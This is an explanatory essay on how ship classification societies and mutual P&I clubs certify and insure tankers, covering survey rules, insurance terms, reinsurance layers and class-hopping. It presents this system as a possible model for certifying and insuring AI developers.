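# Ship classification and mutual marine insurance as a precedent for certifying and insuring AI developers

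## Who certifies and who insures a ship

In ship classification, private bodies called classification societies write technical rules for ships, survey ships against those rules and certify the ones that comply. A ship with a valid certificate is "in class". Insurers generally want a ship to be in class before they cover it, governments accept class as evidence that the ship meets international safety law, and traders ask about class before they hire a ship or load cargo. But the shipowner chooses and pays the society. Marine insurance is partly mutual. Shipowners form protection and indemnity clubs, or simply clubs, to cover one another's liabilities to third parties.

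Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have AI developers or their systems certified by independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed or approved by a government, and would make insurance depend on the result. Shipping has worked in roughly this way for generations, with some conspicuous failures. Its record offers evidence on whether a private certificate can safely decide who gets insurance when the party being judged pays for the certificate, a question that for AI can so far be answered mostly in theory.

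### One tanker and its contracts

Suppose a company in the Marshall Islands owns a fifteen-year-old oil tanker and nothing else. A management firm in Athens hires the crew, orders repairs and deals with the surveyors. The ship is registered in Liberia, its flag state, which is legally responsible for its safety certificates. A classification society based in Tokyo certifies the hull and machinery. A hull insurer in London covers damage to the ship itself, and a club in Norway covers what the owner may owe others for injuries to sailors, lost or damaged cargo, or oil pollution on a coast. An oil trader in Geneva charters (hires) the ship for a voyage to Rotterdam, where Dutch officials may board it under port state control, a country's inspection of foreign ships in its ports.

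It is normal for a ship to have ties to several countries. At the start of 2026, Greece, China and Japan had the largest fleets by ownership, while Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the largest registers, according to *Maritime and other transport*, a statistics page from UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body. The tanker *Prestige*, which sank off Spain in 2002, had a Bahamian flag, an owner domiciled in Liberia, an operator based in Greece and an American classification society, according to the US appeal court judgment in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (Livingston, 2012).

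Most of the money passes through the owner. The charterer pays the owner for the voyage, and the owner pays the manager's fee, the hull insurer's premium, the club's "calls" (the mutual equivalent of a premium), the flag state's registration charges and the society's survey fees. Only the owner pays for the certificate, except that the shipyard may contract with the society while the ship is being built.

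Many others rely on the certificate. Hull insurers and clubs both use it when they decide on cover, as De Bruyne explains in *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies*. Charterers often ask the owner or the society to confirm that the ship is in class. Cargo owners hardly need to check, because a ship without class is very unlikely to be trading. For each of them, the certificate replaces an inspection they would otherwise have to arrange. The flag state relies on the society too. Port states send their own inspectors, who carry out about 45 inspections a day across the region of the Paris MoU, the European and North Atlantic agreement on port state control, according to its *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). But even they cannot thoroughly inspect every ship that calls.

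The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) represents the leading societies. Its *Class societies in a nutshell* (2022) lists underwriters, financiers, charterers, port state authorities and seafarers among those who rely on the societies. But IACS's longer information paper, *Classification societies* (2022), denies that a certificate is a warranty of safety, fitness for purpose or seaworthiness. It says a certificate attests only that the ship complies with the society's own published rules. IACS has a fair reason for denying more, since a society has no control over how the owner crews, loads and maintains the ship between surveys. Insurers, however, still care whether the ship is safe, fit for purpose and seaworthy.

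The insurer is not a party to the survey contract either. If the London hull insurer suspects that the society has been lenient, it cannot withhold the society's fee or replace the surveyor, but it can put pressure on the owner through the terms of the policy.

### From a list for underwriters to a service for owners

Ship classification began with insurers, who at first paid for it. In the eighteenth century, London's marine underwriters, who insured ships and cargoes, did much of their business at Edward Lloyd's coffee house and often knew little about the ships they were asked to insure. An underwriter pricing a voyage had to inspect the ship or rely on second-hand reports, according to *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping*, a University of Oxford business-history case study.

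In 1760 customers of the coffee house formed the Society for the Registry of Shipping, the ancestor of Lloyd's Register, and in 1764 it published its first register of ships. *The Lloyd's Register Archive* (Wilcox, Phillipson and colleagues, 2025) confirms the 1760 date but adds that historians know little about how the society ran itself before 1834. Its administrative records have disappeared, reputedly in the fire that destroyed the Royal Exchange in 1838, but most of the registers survive. They graded each ship's hull A, E, I, O or U and its equipment good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the words for equipment, which is where the expression "A1" comes from.

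Subscriptions to the book funded the surveyors, according to Lloyd's Register's *Brief history*, and builders paid nothing to have a ship entered. A business of this kind has to keep non-subscribers from reading the book, and the society tried to do so by fining subscribers who showed their copy to an outsider.

The ratings were not neutral, even though their users paid for them. Underwriters held nearly all the seats on the society's committee, and in 1797 the society changed its rules so that a London-built ship could stay in the first class for thirteen years and an identical ship from another British port for only eight. The change infuriated shipowners. A rival society, which Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping* dates to 1797, published its own register in 1799. The shipowners' Red Book competed with the underwriters' Green Book for more than three decades, although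 most ships appeared in both.

Neither book prospered. The underwriters admitted in 1829 that they had lost an average of £500 a year for twenty years, and by 1833 the Green Book had 163 subscribers and the Red Book 75. The Oxford study concludes that competition made classification less accurate. It relies on complaints from the time that standards differed from port to port and that nobody supervised the surveyors properly. It has no count of ships lost, so its conclusion is plausible but not proven.

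The two registers merged in 1834 under a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. The new society, Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping, published rules for construction and survey that year. Wilcox and colleagues report that it also appointed 63 surveyors at ports around the United Kingdom.

The main source of money also changed at roughly this time, from subscribers to shipowners, though the evidence is thin. The clearest account comes from a weak source, the website Codie. According to it, sales of the list and membership fees could not cover the cost of proper surveys, the government refused to help, and from 1834 most revenue came from surveys that the society sold to owners. No finance minutes survive, but the Oxford figures also suggest that subscriptions were not enough. The 1834 register had 721 subscribers at an ordinary rate of three guineas,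 and four insurance companies agreed to pay 100 guineas each, which makes about £2,700 a year. The first principal surveyor earned £500, and thirteen surveyors in the ports averaged £150 to £200. Those fourteen salaries alone would have used up most or all of the subscriptions, leaving little or nothing for printing and other staff.

Having owners pay had an advantage, because a society funded by survey fees has no need to keep its register secret. IACS now includes publication of a register in its definition of a classification society. The same definition bars shipowners and shipbuilders from controlling a society but allows them to be its customers, which is the weakness of the arrangement. *The changing role of classification societies in international shipping practice* (2008) argues that the present system leads to unhealthy competition because a society must ultimately heed the owner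 who pays it.

Classification societies also have a reason to be strict, because an owner gains little from a certificate that insurers ignore. A society that wants customers therefore needs a reputation for refusing some of them. The owners of a steamer sued Lloyd's Register in 1878 for suspending the ship's class, and lost. The judge observed that the value of a classification "consists only in the confidence which it gives to the public". Whether the need for that confidence keeps a society strict depends on how quickly outsiders notice lax surveys, and the defects a survey misses may not come to light until the ship meets bad weather years later.

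The early Lloyd's Register evidently did not rely on reputation alone. It paid its surveyors several times what skilled city workers earned, barred them from holding a stake in any ship they inspected, and often moved them between ports. From 1840, a Visitation Committee toured the ports to check on the surveyors.

Classification spread to other countries and insurance markets. Bureau Veritas opened in Antwerp in 1828, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) traces its origins to 1862, and Det Norske Veritas followed in 1864, after Norwegian insurance societies had adopted common construction rules. But in 1881, 49 per cent of the vessels in Lloyd's Register's book still had no class, and an equal share held an A rating, according to Wilcox and colleagues' study of 901,081 register entries from 1809 to 1881.

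Seven leading societies founded IACS in 1968. Its 12 members in 2024 classed over 90 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, according to IACS's *Annual Review 2024* (2025). ABS is the largest society by its own account, with 312 million gross tons in class at the end of 2025 (*Annual Review 2025*; gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume). More than 50 other societies remain outside IACS. Their share of tonnage is small, but they could still class many ships, because UNCTAD counts around 116,000 merchant vessels of at least 100 gross tons and only some 62,000 of them exceed 1,000.

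### Surveys, repairs and the loss of class

A classification society starts work before a ship is built, when its engineers review the design plans against its rules. Its surveyors then visit the shipyard and the makers of the steel, the engine and other key components, and attend the sea trials. If the results satisfy the society, it assigns class and issues a certificate. The rules cover hull strength, propulsion, steering, power generation and other essential systems. They generally don't cover other factors that affect the outcome of a voyage, such as the number and qualifications of the crew.

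After delivery the ship enters a five-year cycle of surveys, which the IACS information paper sets out as follows.

| Survey | When | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Within three months either side of each anniversary date | General inspection of hull, equipment and machinery, with some tests; several hours to a few days |
| Intermediate | From three months before the second anniversary to three months after the third | Structural checks that grow stricter with the ship's age; for some ships, thickness measurement and dry-docking |
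| Bottom | Twice in five years, at most 36 months apart | Examination of the outside of the hull, in dry dock or afloat |
| Special | Every five years | Extensive examination of structure, machinery and systems, in most cases partly out of the water, with thickness measurement; up to several weeks |

Thickness measurement, or gauging, matters most on old tankers. Salt water and cargo corrode the steel from inside the tanks, and a plate covered in rust and old paint can look passable even when it has lost much of its thickness. A technician holds an ultrasonic probe against the plate, and the instrument calculates the thickness of the remaining steel from the time an echo takes to return from the far side. The surveyor compares the readings with the wastage that the rules allow, and the owner must deal with any steel that is too thin. Livingston notes that surveyors go inside a tanker's ballast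 and cargo tanks for this purpose during the special survey.

Even so, a survey checks only a sample of the ship. According to the IACS paper, a surveyor may go aboard only once in twelve months and cannot examine the entire structure, so the surveyor uses guidelines based on experience and the ship's age to find the places where corrosion, stress or fatigue are most likely. Between visits the society depends on the owner, who must report any damage or deterioration that might affect class. This makes the system a good deal stronger than the sampling suggests if the owner is conscientious, but weaker if the owner is short of money and would rather not know about damage. The society may be unable to tell which kind of owner it is dealing with until the next survey.

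When a surveyor finds a defect, the remedy depends on how serious it is. Damage or wastage that threatens the ship's structural or watertight integrity requires prompt and thorough repair. If the surveyor can accept the damage or a temporary repair for a while, the society issues a condition of class, which is a repair, measurement or survey that the owner must complete by a set date to keep class. Older documents call this a "recommendation", though it is mandatory. Meanwhile, the ship stays in class and keeps trading. An underwriter in 1764 could see a ship's grade, but today's societies have mostly dropped grades, and a ship is simply in class or out of it. To tell a sound ship from one with overdue steel repairs, an insurer therefore has to check the conditions of class as well.

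A ship's class is suspended automatically if its special survey is overdue, although the society may allow up to three months' grace in exceptional circumstances. Suspension is also automatic if an annual or intermediate survey isn't completed within its window. For a ship with an anniversary date of 15 April, the window for the annual survey runs from 16 January to 15 July. If an owner misses the deadline for a condition of class, however, the society decides whether to suspend class, and it can agree beforehand to postpone the date. That discretion is sensible, since a repair yard may have no free dock, but it also lets a paying customer ask for a favour.

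The society may also suspend class when an owner finds damage but does not request a survey, or makes repairs that affect class without calling a surveyor. If a suspension lasts more than six months, the society withdraws class. It also withdraws class whenever the owner requests it, so an owner who dislikes a society's demands can leave.

When a classification society suspends or withdraws a ship's class, it informs the owner and the flag state and publishes the fact on its website and in databases such as Equasis, which collects information on ships. It notifies underwriters directly only if they ask, even though their profession invented classification.

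### Two certificates from one visit

A class certificate is issued under a private contract and certifies that a ship complies with a private body's rules. A trading ship also needs statutory certificates, which carry the flag state's authority and certify that the ship complies with international conventions, chiefly the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Statutory certificates also cover matters that class rules generally do not, such as life-saving appliances.

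The law of the sea requires a flag state to take the measures necessary for safety on its ships. Many flag states lack the technical experience, staff or worldwide presence to survey ships themselves, and the conventions let them delegate this work to a recognised organisation, usually a classification society. A written agreement sets out how much authority the state delegates to the society. In most cases the society can demand repairs and, if the owner does not make them, withdraw the statutory certificate.

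De Bruyne distinguishes private classification, which can be voluntary, from public statutory certification, which is compulsory. The two are less separate for the imaginary tanker, because SOLAS requires a ship to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical requirements of a recognised society, or equivalent national standards, and so brings the private rules into public law by reference. A class survey can also count as the statutory survey where the two cover the same ground. If the tanker loses class, Liberia will generally invalidate its statutory certificates for construction and equipment.

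The same surveyor usually does both the class and the statutory surveys. Societies typically carry them out at the same time, according to Livingston, and IACS members generally decline statutory work on ships that they do not class, except for safety management and security certification. Combining the surveys saves the owner a second visit and avoids opening the same tanks twice. But it also means that the flag state and the insurer often rely on one person's findings from a single survey of the hull, so an insurer who is reassured by seeing both certificates in order may well be counting one inspection twice.

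## How clubs and hull insurers use class

An insurer that relies on a class certificate has to decide in advance what happens if the ship loses class, or if the owner changes classification society or puts off a repair. The imaginary tanker's club and hull insurer both make class a condition of cover, but they differ on what the owner loses by breaking that condition.

### What the clubs demand

Under *Rule 8* of the Norwegian club Gard, a ship must remain classed with a Gard-approved classification society for as long as it is insured. Gard normally approves only members of IACS, but it makes exceptions, for example for small Norwegian coastal vessels. It also monitors the societies' performance to keep competition for tonnage from lowering their standards.

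The owner must also promptly tell the society about anything that has or may have damaged the ship. That includes running aground on a soft bottom, even if the propeller and rudder look fine afterwards. The owner must meet the society's conditions of class on time and keep the flag state's certificates valid.

Gard can also see the files of any society that has ever classed the ship. Societies normally release these only with the owner's approval, which the owner gives in advance by accepting Gard's rules. This access partly makes up for the insurer not being a party to the survey contract. But Gard's stated reasons for opening the files are to investigate an incident, defend a claim and check that the owner has kept the rules, and at least the first two arise after something has gone wrong.

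The London P&I Club's *Class 5 P&I Rules & Clauses* (2026) impose nearly the same duties. London requires 30 days' notice before an owner changes classification society, while Gard requires immediate notice of a change and a list of all outstanding conditions of class.

The penalty depends on whether the tanker stays in class. If it leaves approved class, or the society suspends its class, cover ends automatically under Gard's *Rule 25*, without notice from either side, though Gard can continue or reinstate it. If the owner misses a deadline but the society leaves the ship in class, the policy stays in force, but Gard can reject any claim that arises during the breach.

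Suppose the society has told the owner to replace some corroded deck plating by 1 June, and the owner has not done it. On 10 June a sailor falls from a ladder in the engine room. The plating had nothing to do with the fall, but Gard may still refuse the claim, because its rule applies "regardless of whether the breach is or is not causative". The rule spares the club from having to prove what caused a loss, which can be very hard after a ship has sunk, though it looks harsh in a case like this.

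The clubs have some discretion in applying these rules. Gard may waive a requirement in writing if the owner offers "strong and persuasive reasons". The London club's Members' Committee can allow a claim despite a breach, and The Swedish Club may reduce compensation instead of refusing it. Gard cannot use Rule 8 to deny a claim if the ship has all its certificates but the crew causes an accident by ignoring the safety rules those certificates are based on. Owners buy liability insurance largely to cover such mistakes.

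### What a hull insurer demands

The London market has standard clauses for hull insurance, which an insurer and an owner can adopt or change. The Institute of London Underwriters' *Institute Time Clauses Hulls* (1995) require the owner and manager to keep the ship in class with a society "agreed by the Underwriters" and to comply on time with any condition of class that bears on seaworthiness. If they don't, the insurer is free of liability from the date of the breach, unless it has agreed otherwise in writing. If the ship is at sea on that date, cover lasts until it reaches the next port.

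A separate clause ends the insurance automatically if the ship changes society, if its class lapses or the society suspends or withdraws it, or if a periodic survey becomes overdue. Again, a ship at sea keeps its cover until the next port. If the ship lost class because of damage that the policy covers, such as a fire, the cover ends only if the ship sails from that port without the society's approval.

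These clauses give the society a good deal of discretion. When a society extends a survey or postpones a repair for a paying customer, it also keeps the customer's insurance in force. The hull insurer can ask for the society's records, but it has no say in the postponement.

London insurers had difficulty imposing these terms. Jeff Allen, who ran a marine consultancy, reported in *The Institute Time Clauses-Hulls 1/11/95* (Allen, 1995) that the International Chamber of Shipping and groups of Asian and Greek shipowners threatened that their members might have to look elsewhere for cover. Many policies still use the 1983 clauses. Cefor's *Clause 4*, a commentary from the Nordic marine insurers' association, reproduces the 1983 termination clause, which ends cover on a change or loss of class but does not mention overdue surveys. An owner who can negotiate the older wording therefore has cover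 that depends less on keeping surveys up to date.

Under the Nordic Marine Insurance Plan, the Nordic insurers' standard terms, loss or suspension of class also ends cover unless the insurer agrees to continue it. A ship at sea stays covered only to the nearest safe port, on the insurer's instructions. But a change of society does not end cover. Cefor explains that the Plan treats it as an alteration of the risk, which allows the insurer to cancel on 14 days' notice. If the tanker moved from its Tokyo society to another IACS member without telling anyone, its London hull cover would end at the next port, while a Nordic hull policy would continue until the insurer cancelled it. The club cover would also continue, but the owner could not recover for claims arising while it was in breach of its duty to report the change.

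### How a mutual sets its price

A club has no shareholders. Gard's *Rule 10* describes the club's product as "insurance at cost", which means that the members together pay for their claims, the reinsurance and the administration.

Before each policy year, Gard estimates what a ship will cost to insure and charges its owner that amount, the estimated total call, in three instalments. If claims turn out higher than expected, or investments earn less, the club can levy a supplementary call, so an owner may owe more long after the year has ended because other members' ships had accidents. If the year goes well, the club can return money. Under the clubs' common rules, an owner who moves to another club can pay a release call to settle future supplementary calls in advance.

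The owner's claims record strongly influences the price. Gard normally looks at the previous six years and compares the owner's claims, plus its share of pooled claims and reinsurance costs, with the premiums it paid. It considers a ratio of about 90 per cent acceptable, because roughly a tenth of the premium has to cover claims not yet reported. If the tanker's owner paid $250,000 a year, or $1.5 million over the six years, a 90 per cent ratio would mean $1.35 million in claims and shared costs. If these came to $2 million, the ratio would be 133 per cent, and the owner could expect difficult talks before renewal.

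Gard can also treat all ships under the same management as one fleet. Otherwise, an owner could start each ship with a clean record by setting up a new company for it. The tanker's owner has only one ship, but Gard can take into account the record of the ship's manager in Athens.

Clubs also make general increases. *2026 general increase information*, a compilation of the clubs' announcements, shows that NorthStandard decided on a 5 per cent rise. Under Gard's *Rule 11*, the club makes the general change first and may then add a further change to an individual member's price to reflect the member's loss record or a change in the risks covered.

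But the premium is a much weaker measure of how likely a ship is to cause a disaster. Gard spreads the cost of large claims across all its members because it considers such claims random. This is fair to an owner who has had one very unlucky loss, but it means the premium mostly reflects fairly frequent claims, such as those for injuries and damaged cargo. An old tanker can have few of these before its hull fails.

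### A threshold for cover, with little effect on price

Clubs and hull insurers use class mainly as a threshold. A ship needs approved class to get and keep cover, but owners do not normally pay a lower premium for holding a particular society's certificate.

Gard's list of what it normally considers when pricing a ship includes the ship's type, flag, age, tonnage and trade, its cargoes and contracts, its crew and managers, the size of the deductible (the part of each claim that the owner bears) and the loss record. The list omits the classification society, which inspects the hull, even though it includes flag and crew nationality. This suggests that the society matters less to the price than those factors, but does not prove that it never matters, because Gard may consider anything relevant.

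The International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023) provides for a committee through which the clubs judge whether one another's premiums are unreasonably high or low. The committee considers all relevant matters, and the agreement names the owner's record and the ship's type, trading pattern, crew and flag, but not its classification society.

Reinsurance is simpler still. According to Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year arranged through the International Group* (2025), each ship pays a flat rate per gross ton that depends on its type:

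| Type of ship | Rate per gross ton, 2026/27 | Change from 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Tankers carrying persistent oil, such as crude | $0.5758 | −8.0% |
| Clean tankers | $0.4337 | none |
| Dry cargo ships | $0.5751 | −5.0% |
| Container ships | $1.0237 | +15.0% |
| Passenger ships | $3.1472 | −8.5% |

If the imaginary tanker measures 60,000 gross tons and carries crude oil, its reinsurance costs about $34,500 a year. A newer, better-maintained tanker of the same size and trade would cost the same to reinsure. The Group adjusts rates according to each category's past claims, so every container-ship owner, however careful, pays 15 per cent more in 2026/27.

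Owners sometimes ask for a discount because they have invested in safety. Gard usually declines until the measures "actually show an effect" in fewer claims. An owner who maintains a ship well beyond the classification society's minimum may eventually pay less because of a better claims record, but the certificate doesn't show the extra maintenance.

The evidence on hull insurance is thinner because underwriters negotiate most premiums privately. An owner who uses a weak society could well pay more. Still, under the standard clauses, the parties agree on the society before cover begins, which is consistent with using class as a threshold for cover. Cargo insurance comes closer to using class to set prices. Under a common London clause, the agreed rates apply only to cargo on ships that meet certain class and age standards, and underwriters set separate terms for the rest. The clause still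 uses class only to divide ships into two groups, not to rank them.

This differs from the graded register of 1764 and from a credit rating, where a borrower tends to pay more interest with each step down the scale. The advantage of the modern arrangement is that an owner cannot pay a higher premium to keep an unclassed ship insured with the same club. The drawback is that it gives owners little reason to exceed the minimum and makes losing class extremely expensive. The law firm CMS notes that loss of class often puts the owner in default on its loans and inevitably leads to loss of insurance. A surveyor who knows this may well prefer setting a later repair date to recommending suspension.

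### The clubs' own surveys

Clubs send their own surveyors to older ships rather than relying on class alone, which partly solves the problem of an insurer counting one inspection twice.

Gard's *Rule 9* requires a survey, before or shortly after entry, for ships at least 12 years old that are either tankers or above 1,000 gross tons. The age falls to 10 for a tanker that has carried heavy fuel oil as cargo in the past year. West P&I's *Condition surveys* sets a general threshold of 10 years. Either club would require a survey of the fifteen-year-old tanker.

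A club can also survey a ship after a casualty, a run of claims or a detention by port state control. Gard immediately surveys any ship that a port state control regime has blacklisted or banned. The owner normally pays for the entry survey. The club pays for later surveys but adds their cost to the owner's loss record, which may raise the premium.

The club's surveyor inspects more than the hull. Gard's surveyors can examine machinery, logbooks and certificates, and check the crew's qualifications and general competence. West's surveyors assess how well the officers manage the ship. These surveys therefore cover the crew, which class rules mostly leave out. The surveyor lists any defects, and the owner must correct them.

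If the surveyor finds leaking hatch covers, Gard may refuse to cover water damage to cargo until the owner repairs them, or it may raise the deductible. The London club can exclude accidents caused by the defect or terminate the insurance at once. So a ship's condition can change the terms of cover by degrees, but mainly through the club's own survey. This is because a ship with good hatches would have the same class certificate as one whose leak the classification society had missed.

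Like the societies, the clubs avoid vouching for a ship. The London P&I Club states in its rules that an inspection is not an approval, a warranty or a certification.

Since the *Erika* and *Prestige* disasters, clubs in the International Group have also shared their survey findings. A new club can obtain the reports of any survey carried out for the owner's old club, and the owner consents to this by applying. However, Gard does not pass on class records it obtained from a society unless the owner expressly agrees. If every club in the Group refuses the ship, the owner may have to insure it outside the Group, possibly at a higher price.

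### A $900 million claim

The International Group's twelve clubs share large claims and buy reinsurance together, so that an accident too large for one club to cover does not bankrupt it. The policy year starts on 20 February.

Suppose the tanker causes a collision during the 2026/27 year, a court holds the owner liable for $900 million, and no legal limit reduces the sum. Leaving aside the owner's deductible, the layers Gard describes would divide the claim as follows.

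| Part of the claim | Amount | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | $10 million | The tanker's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | $90 million | The Group's clubs, through their pool |
| $100 million to $750 million | $650 million | Reinsurers and Hydra, the Group's own reinsurance company |
| $750 million to $900 million | $150 million | Reinsurers in the open market |

The Group has placed 27.5 per cent of the $650 million layer through four private deals with reinsurers, which would pay $178.75 million. The open market has taken the other 72.5 per cent, or $471.25 million, but Hydra bears the first $103.6 million of that share each year. If this is the year's only claim of its size, outside reinsurers pay the remaining $367.65 million.

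A larger claim would use up the rest of the second layer, which ends at $1.5 billion, and then a third layer, which ends at $2.35 billion. Above that, the Group has another $1 billion of cover for "overspill" claims. UK P&I Club's *Circular 22.25* explains that the third layer has grown. In 2025/26 it was $600 million, and overspill began at $2.1 billion. If a claim exceeded all the reinsurance, the clubs could levy overspill calls on their members.

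Oil pollution has its own limit, which has long been $1 billion per incident for shipowners. If the whole $900 million were for an oil spill, the clubs would still cover it. If the spill cost $1.5 billion, the clubs would not cover the last $500 million, and the victims would have to pursue a company whose only ship might have sunk.

Claims of this size are rare, but one arose in March 2024, when a container ship covered by Britannia, another club in the Group, brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. World Ports' *The Britannia Group's 2025 Results* reports that the club still could not give the final gross cost of the claim. Britannia's combined ratio was 137.7 per cent, so claims and expenses exceeded premiums by more than a third. Gallagher's *P&I Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026), a broker's survey of the market, puts the Group's combined underwriting loss for 2025–26 at $250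 million.

### Rules against undercutting

If one member of a mutual pays too little, the others have to pay more. The clubs worry that they would harm one another in this way if they competed freely for owners, so the International Group of P&I Clubs has agreed on limits on that competition.

If the tanker's owner wants to move to a cheaper club, the new club must first ask the old one for the owner's claims record and premium. If the owner refuses to let the old club share the record, the new club may not accept the ship.

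If the owner and the new club sign a binding commitment by 30 September for cover starting the following February, they may agree on any premium that is not unreasonably low. After that date, the new club generally cannot charge less than the old club has quoted, unless the committee finds the old club's price unreasonably high.

For two years, a club that breaks these rules cannot use the pool for that ship, except for overspill claims, and the joint reinsurance pays only above $150 million. In the example, the club would bear the first $150 million of the $900 million claim itself, instead of $10 million and a share of the next $90 million. The penalty costs the club nothing in a year when the ship has no large claim, but few clubs would want to risk $150 million to win one tanker's business.

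The clubs call these the minimum restraints necessary, but competition authorities have been less sure. The European Commission exempted the arrangements from competition rules in 1985. When the Group asked for a renewal, the Commission concluded that some aspects were unduly restrictive, according to CMS's *P&I clubs under scrutiny*, which put the Group's share of the world market at about 90 per cent. The Commission granted another exemption in 1999, then opened an investigation in 2010 into whether the agreements reduced competition between clubs or kept other insurers out. It announced in *Antitrust* (2012) that it had closed the case, leaving the arrangements in place, because its inquiry was not conclusive enough to confirm those concerns.

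### The insurance certificate a tanker needs in port

International conventions prevent the owners of most trading ships from saving the premium by sailing uninsured. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, the owner of any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk as cargo must have insurance for pollution damage. Other conventions require cover for spills of a ship's own fuel and for the removal of wrecks.

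The tanker's club sends Liberia a document called a blue card, which confirms that the insurance meets the convention. Liberia then issues a certificate that the ship carries. The Netherlands must ensure that any such tanker entering or leaving Rotterdam has the insurance, whatever its flag, so Dutch officials can ask to see the certificate. Liberia relies on the club's confirmation, and the club relies partly on the society in Tokyo. If the tanker loses class, it is therefore likely to lose access to ports too.

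The certificate also lets victims claim directly from the club under the convention, which they could not do under the policy alone. Clubs normally only reimburse owners. The London P&I Club, for example, pays an owner only after the owner has paid the victims out of its own money. Under that rule, a fishing village would get nothing from the club if the owner went bankrupt before paying. The *Prestige*'s club later relied on such a rule in court.

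The club also cannot refuse to pay the village on the ground that the owner missed a condition of class. It can refuse if the owner caused the damage by wilful misconduct, but it cannot use most of the other defences it would have against the owner. If class lapses, the club must generally keep the insurance in force for three months after notifying the state that it is ending. Making cover depend on class therefore puts pressure on the owner without leaving the victims unpaid.

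The guaranteed amount is modest, however. The convention limits the owner's liability according to the ship's size. For a tanker of 60,000 gross tons, the limit is about 39 million special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit of account), or roughly $55 million. In many countries, victims of a larger spill can then claim from international compensation funds financed by companies that receive oil by sea.

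### Whether clubs make ships safer

There are good reasons to expect clubs to improve safety. Members pay for one another's accidents, so they have a motive to keep bad ships out. Clubs can also refuse a ship, inspect it, demand repairs and see its past surveys and claims. West says it requires surveys in order to maintain and improve standards, and Gard gives much the same reason for its own.

But these are the clubs' own accounts, and they do not show how many accidents the clubs have prevented. A simple comparison between ships inside and outside the Group would not show this either. The clubs turn away ships they consider dangerous, so their fleets would have better records even if their surveys never led to a repair. The ships outside the Group are also a small and unusual set, because the Group has about 90 per cent of the market.

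The clubs also have less financial motive to prevent very large losses than the size of those losses suggests. In the $900 million example, the tanker's club bears $10 million alone, about 1 per cent of the loss, plus its share of what the pool pays. Reinsurers pay most of the rest. They can raise their prices afterwards, but the Group spreads the increase by type of ship, so most of it falls on owners who had nothing to do with the accident. The incentive to prevent injuries and cargo damage is much stronger, because those claims usually stay with the club and go on the owner's record.

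The *Erika* and the *Prestige* both had approved class and club cover when they broke up, so even the two together did not keep the worst ships off the sea.

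## Why owners change societies to avoid repairs

Insurers require an owner to keep a ship in class, but the owner can choose any approved society and switch later. Suppose the society in Tokyo tells the tanker's owner to replace a large area of corroded steel. The owner can pay for the work or look for another society that might demand less. Changing societies to avoid repairs, strict surveys or closer inspection is called class-hopping. The society the ship leaves is called the losing society, and the one it joins is called the gaining society.

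### Ordinary transfers

Owners also change societies for reasons unrelated to repairs. A company that keeps its whole fleet with one society may move a newly bought ship there so that its staff deal with one set of rules. Another society may charge less, or have more surveyors in the ports where the ship now trades. Many changes follow a sale. Cefor's *When the vessel's owner or flag changes* reports that about 6 per cent of the ships in the Nordic insurers' statistics change owner each year, and a new owner may well prefer a different society. Societies openly seek this business. Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class* promises owners a fast, simple and "hassle-free" move.

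A register doesn't show whether an owner changed societies to avoid repairs, known as class-hopping, or for some other reason, and an owner avoiding repairs is unlikely to say so. Sometimes the timing reveals the motive. In 2001 David Moorhouse, then chief executive of Lloyd's Register, described a 25-year-old ship that the society had just surveyed and found to need four major repairs. According to a Reuters report, MarineLink's *ABS, DNV, LR Take Action* (2001), the owner gave notice of a transfer within an hour of hearing this. Moorhouse had an interest in making the competitor that gained the ship look lax, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for leaving so quickly.

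### The owner's calculation

For an owner who cares only about money, switching pays when

saving on repairs > cost of the transfer + added expected cost of detention + added cost of insurance.

The expected cost of detention is the chance that a port state detains the ship multiplied by what the detention would cost, mainly in lost earnings. Only the increase in this expected cost caused by changing societies is relevant to the owner's decision to switch.

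The cost of the transfer depends on the ship's age. Lloyd's Register requires little more than an annual survey for a ship under five years old. A tanker aged fifteen or more must undergo a full special or intermediate survey, whichever is due next, including an examination of the bottom. This requirement deters owners less than it might, because they would soon have to pay for the same survey anyway and Lloyd's Register can usually combine the two. Switching is therefore cheapest shortly before a major survey, when the current society is about to inspect the tanks and measure the steel.

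Insurance does little to deter owners from moving between approved societies, because the choice among them hardly affects the premium. An owner who wants leniency therefore has reason to look for the most lenient society on the approved list.

In this invented example, the Tokyo society wants repairs costing $2.0 million, while the gaining society, starting afresh, would ask for $0.6 million. Switching costs $0.3 million in total: $150,000 for the transfer, $50,000 in higher insurance costs, and an expected $100,000 from detention, because the switch adds ten percentage points to the chance of a detention that would cost $1 million.

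| Invented figures, $ million | Known repairs stay behind | Known repairs follow the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs if the owner stays | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Repairs the gaining society would demand anyway | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Known repairs that follow the ship | 0 | 1.2 |
| Switching costs | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Gain or loss from switching** | **+1.1** | **−0.1** |

In the first case, the owner avoids $1.4 million of repairs and saves $1.1 million after switching costs. In the second, the gaining society learns from the losing society's records that $1.2 million of this work is outstanding and requires the owner to do it. The owner then avoids only $0.2 million of repairs and loses money by switching.

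The owner breaks even on changing societies if $1.1 million of repairs follow the ship to the new society. A transfer rule can therefore remove the profit without catching every defect, and the rules IACS now applies to older ships are aimed at this line of the table. But only recorded repairs can follow a ship, so such a rule gives the owner a new reason to leave early, before the surveyor has measured the plates.

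The calculation also depends on how long the owner means to keep the ship. Corrosion does not reverse, so an owner who avoids a repair this year may face a larger one later. Most of the apparent saving is therefore only a delay if the tanker has ten years of trading ahead, but the saving is real if the owner plans to scrap it in two. The 2010 chapter *The option to change the flag of a vessel* models a change of flag as an option that an owner exercises under uncertainty and can reverse only at a cost. In such models waiting can be the better choice, so an owner who might want to come back should require a larger saving before leaving. The same reasoning applies to changing class, but it hardly restrains the owner of a ship on its last few voyages. Class-hopping is therefore most attractive for old ships, which tend to need the most steel replaced.

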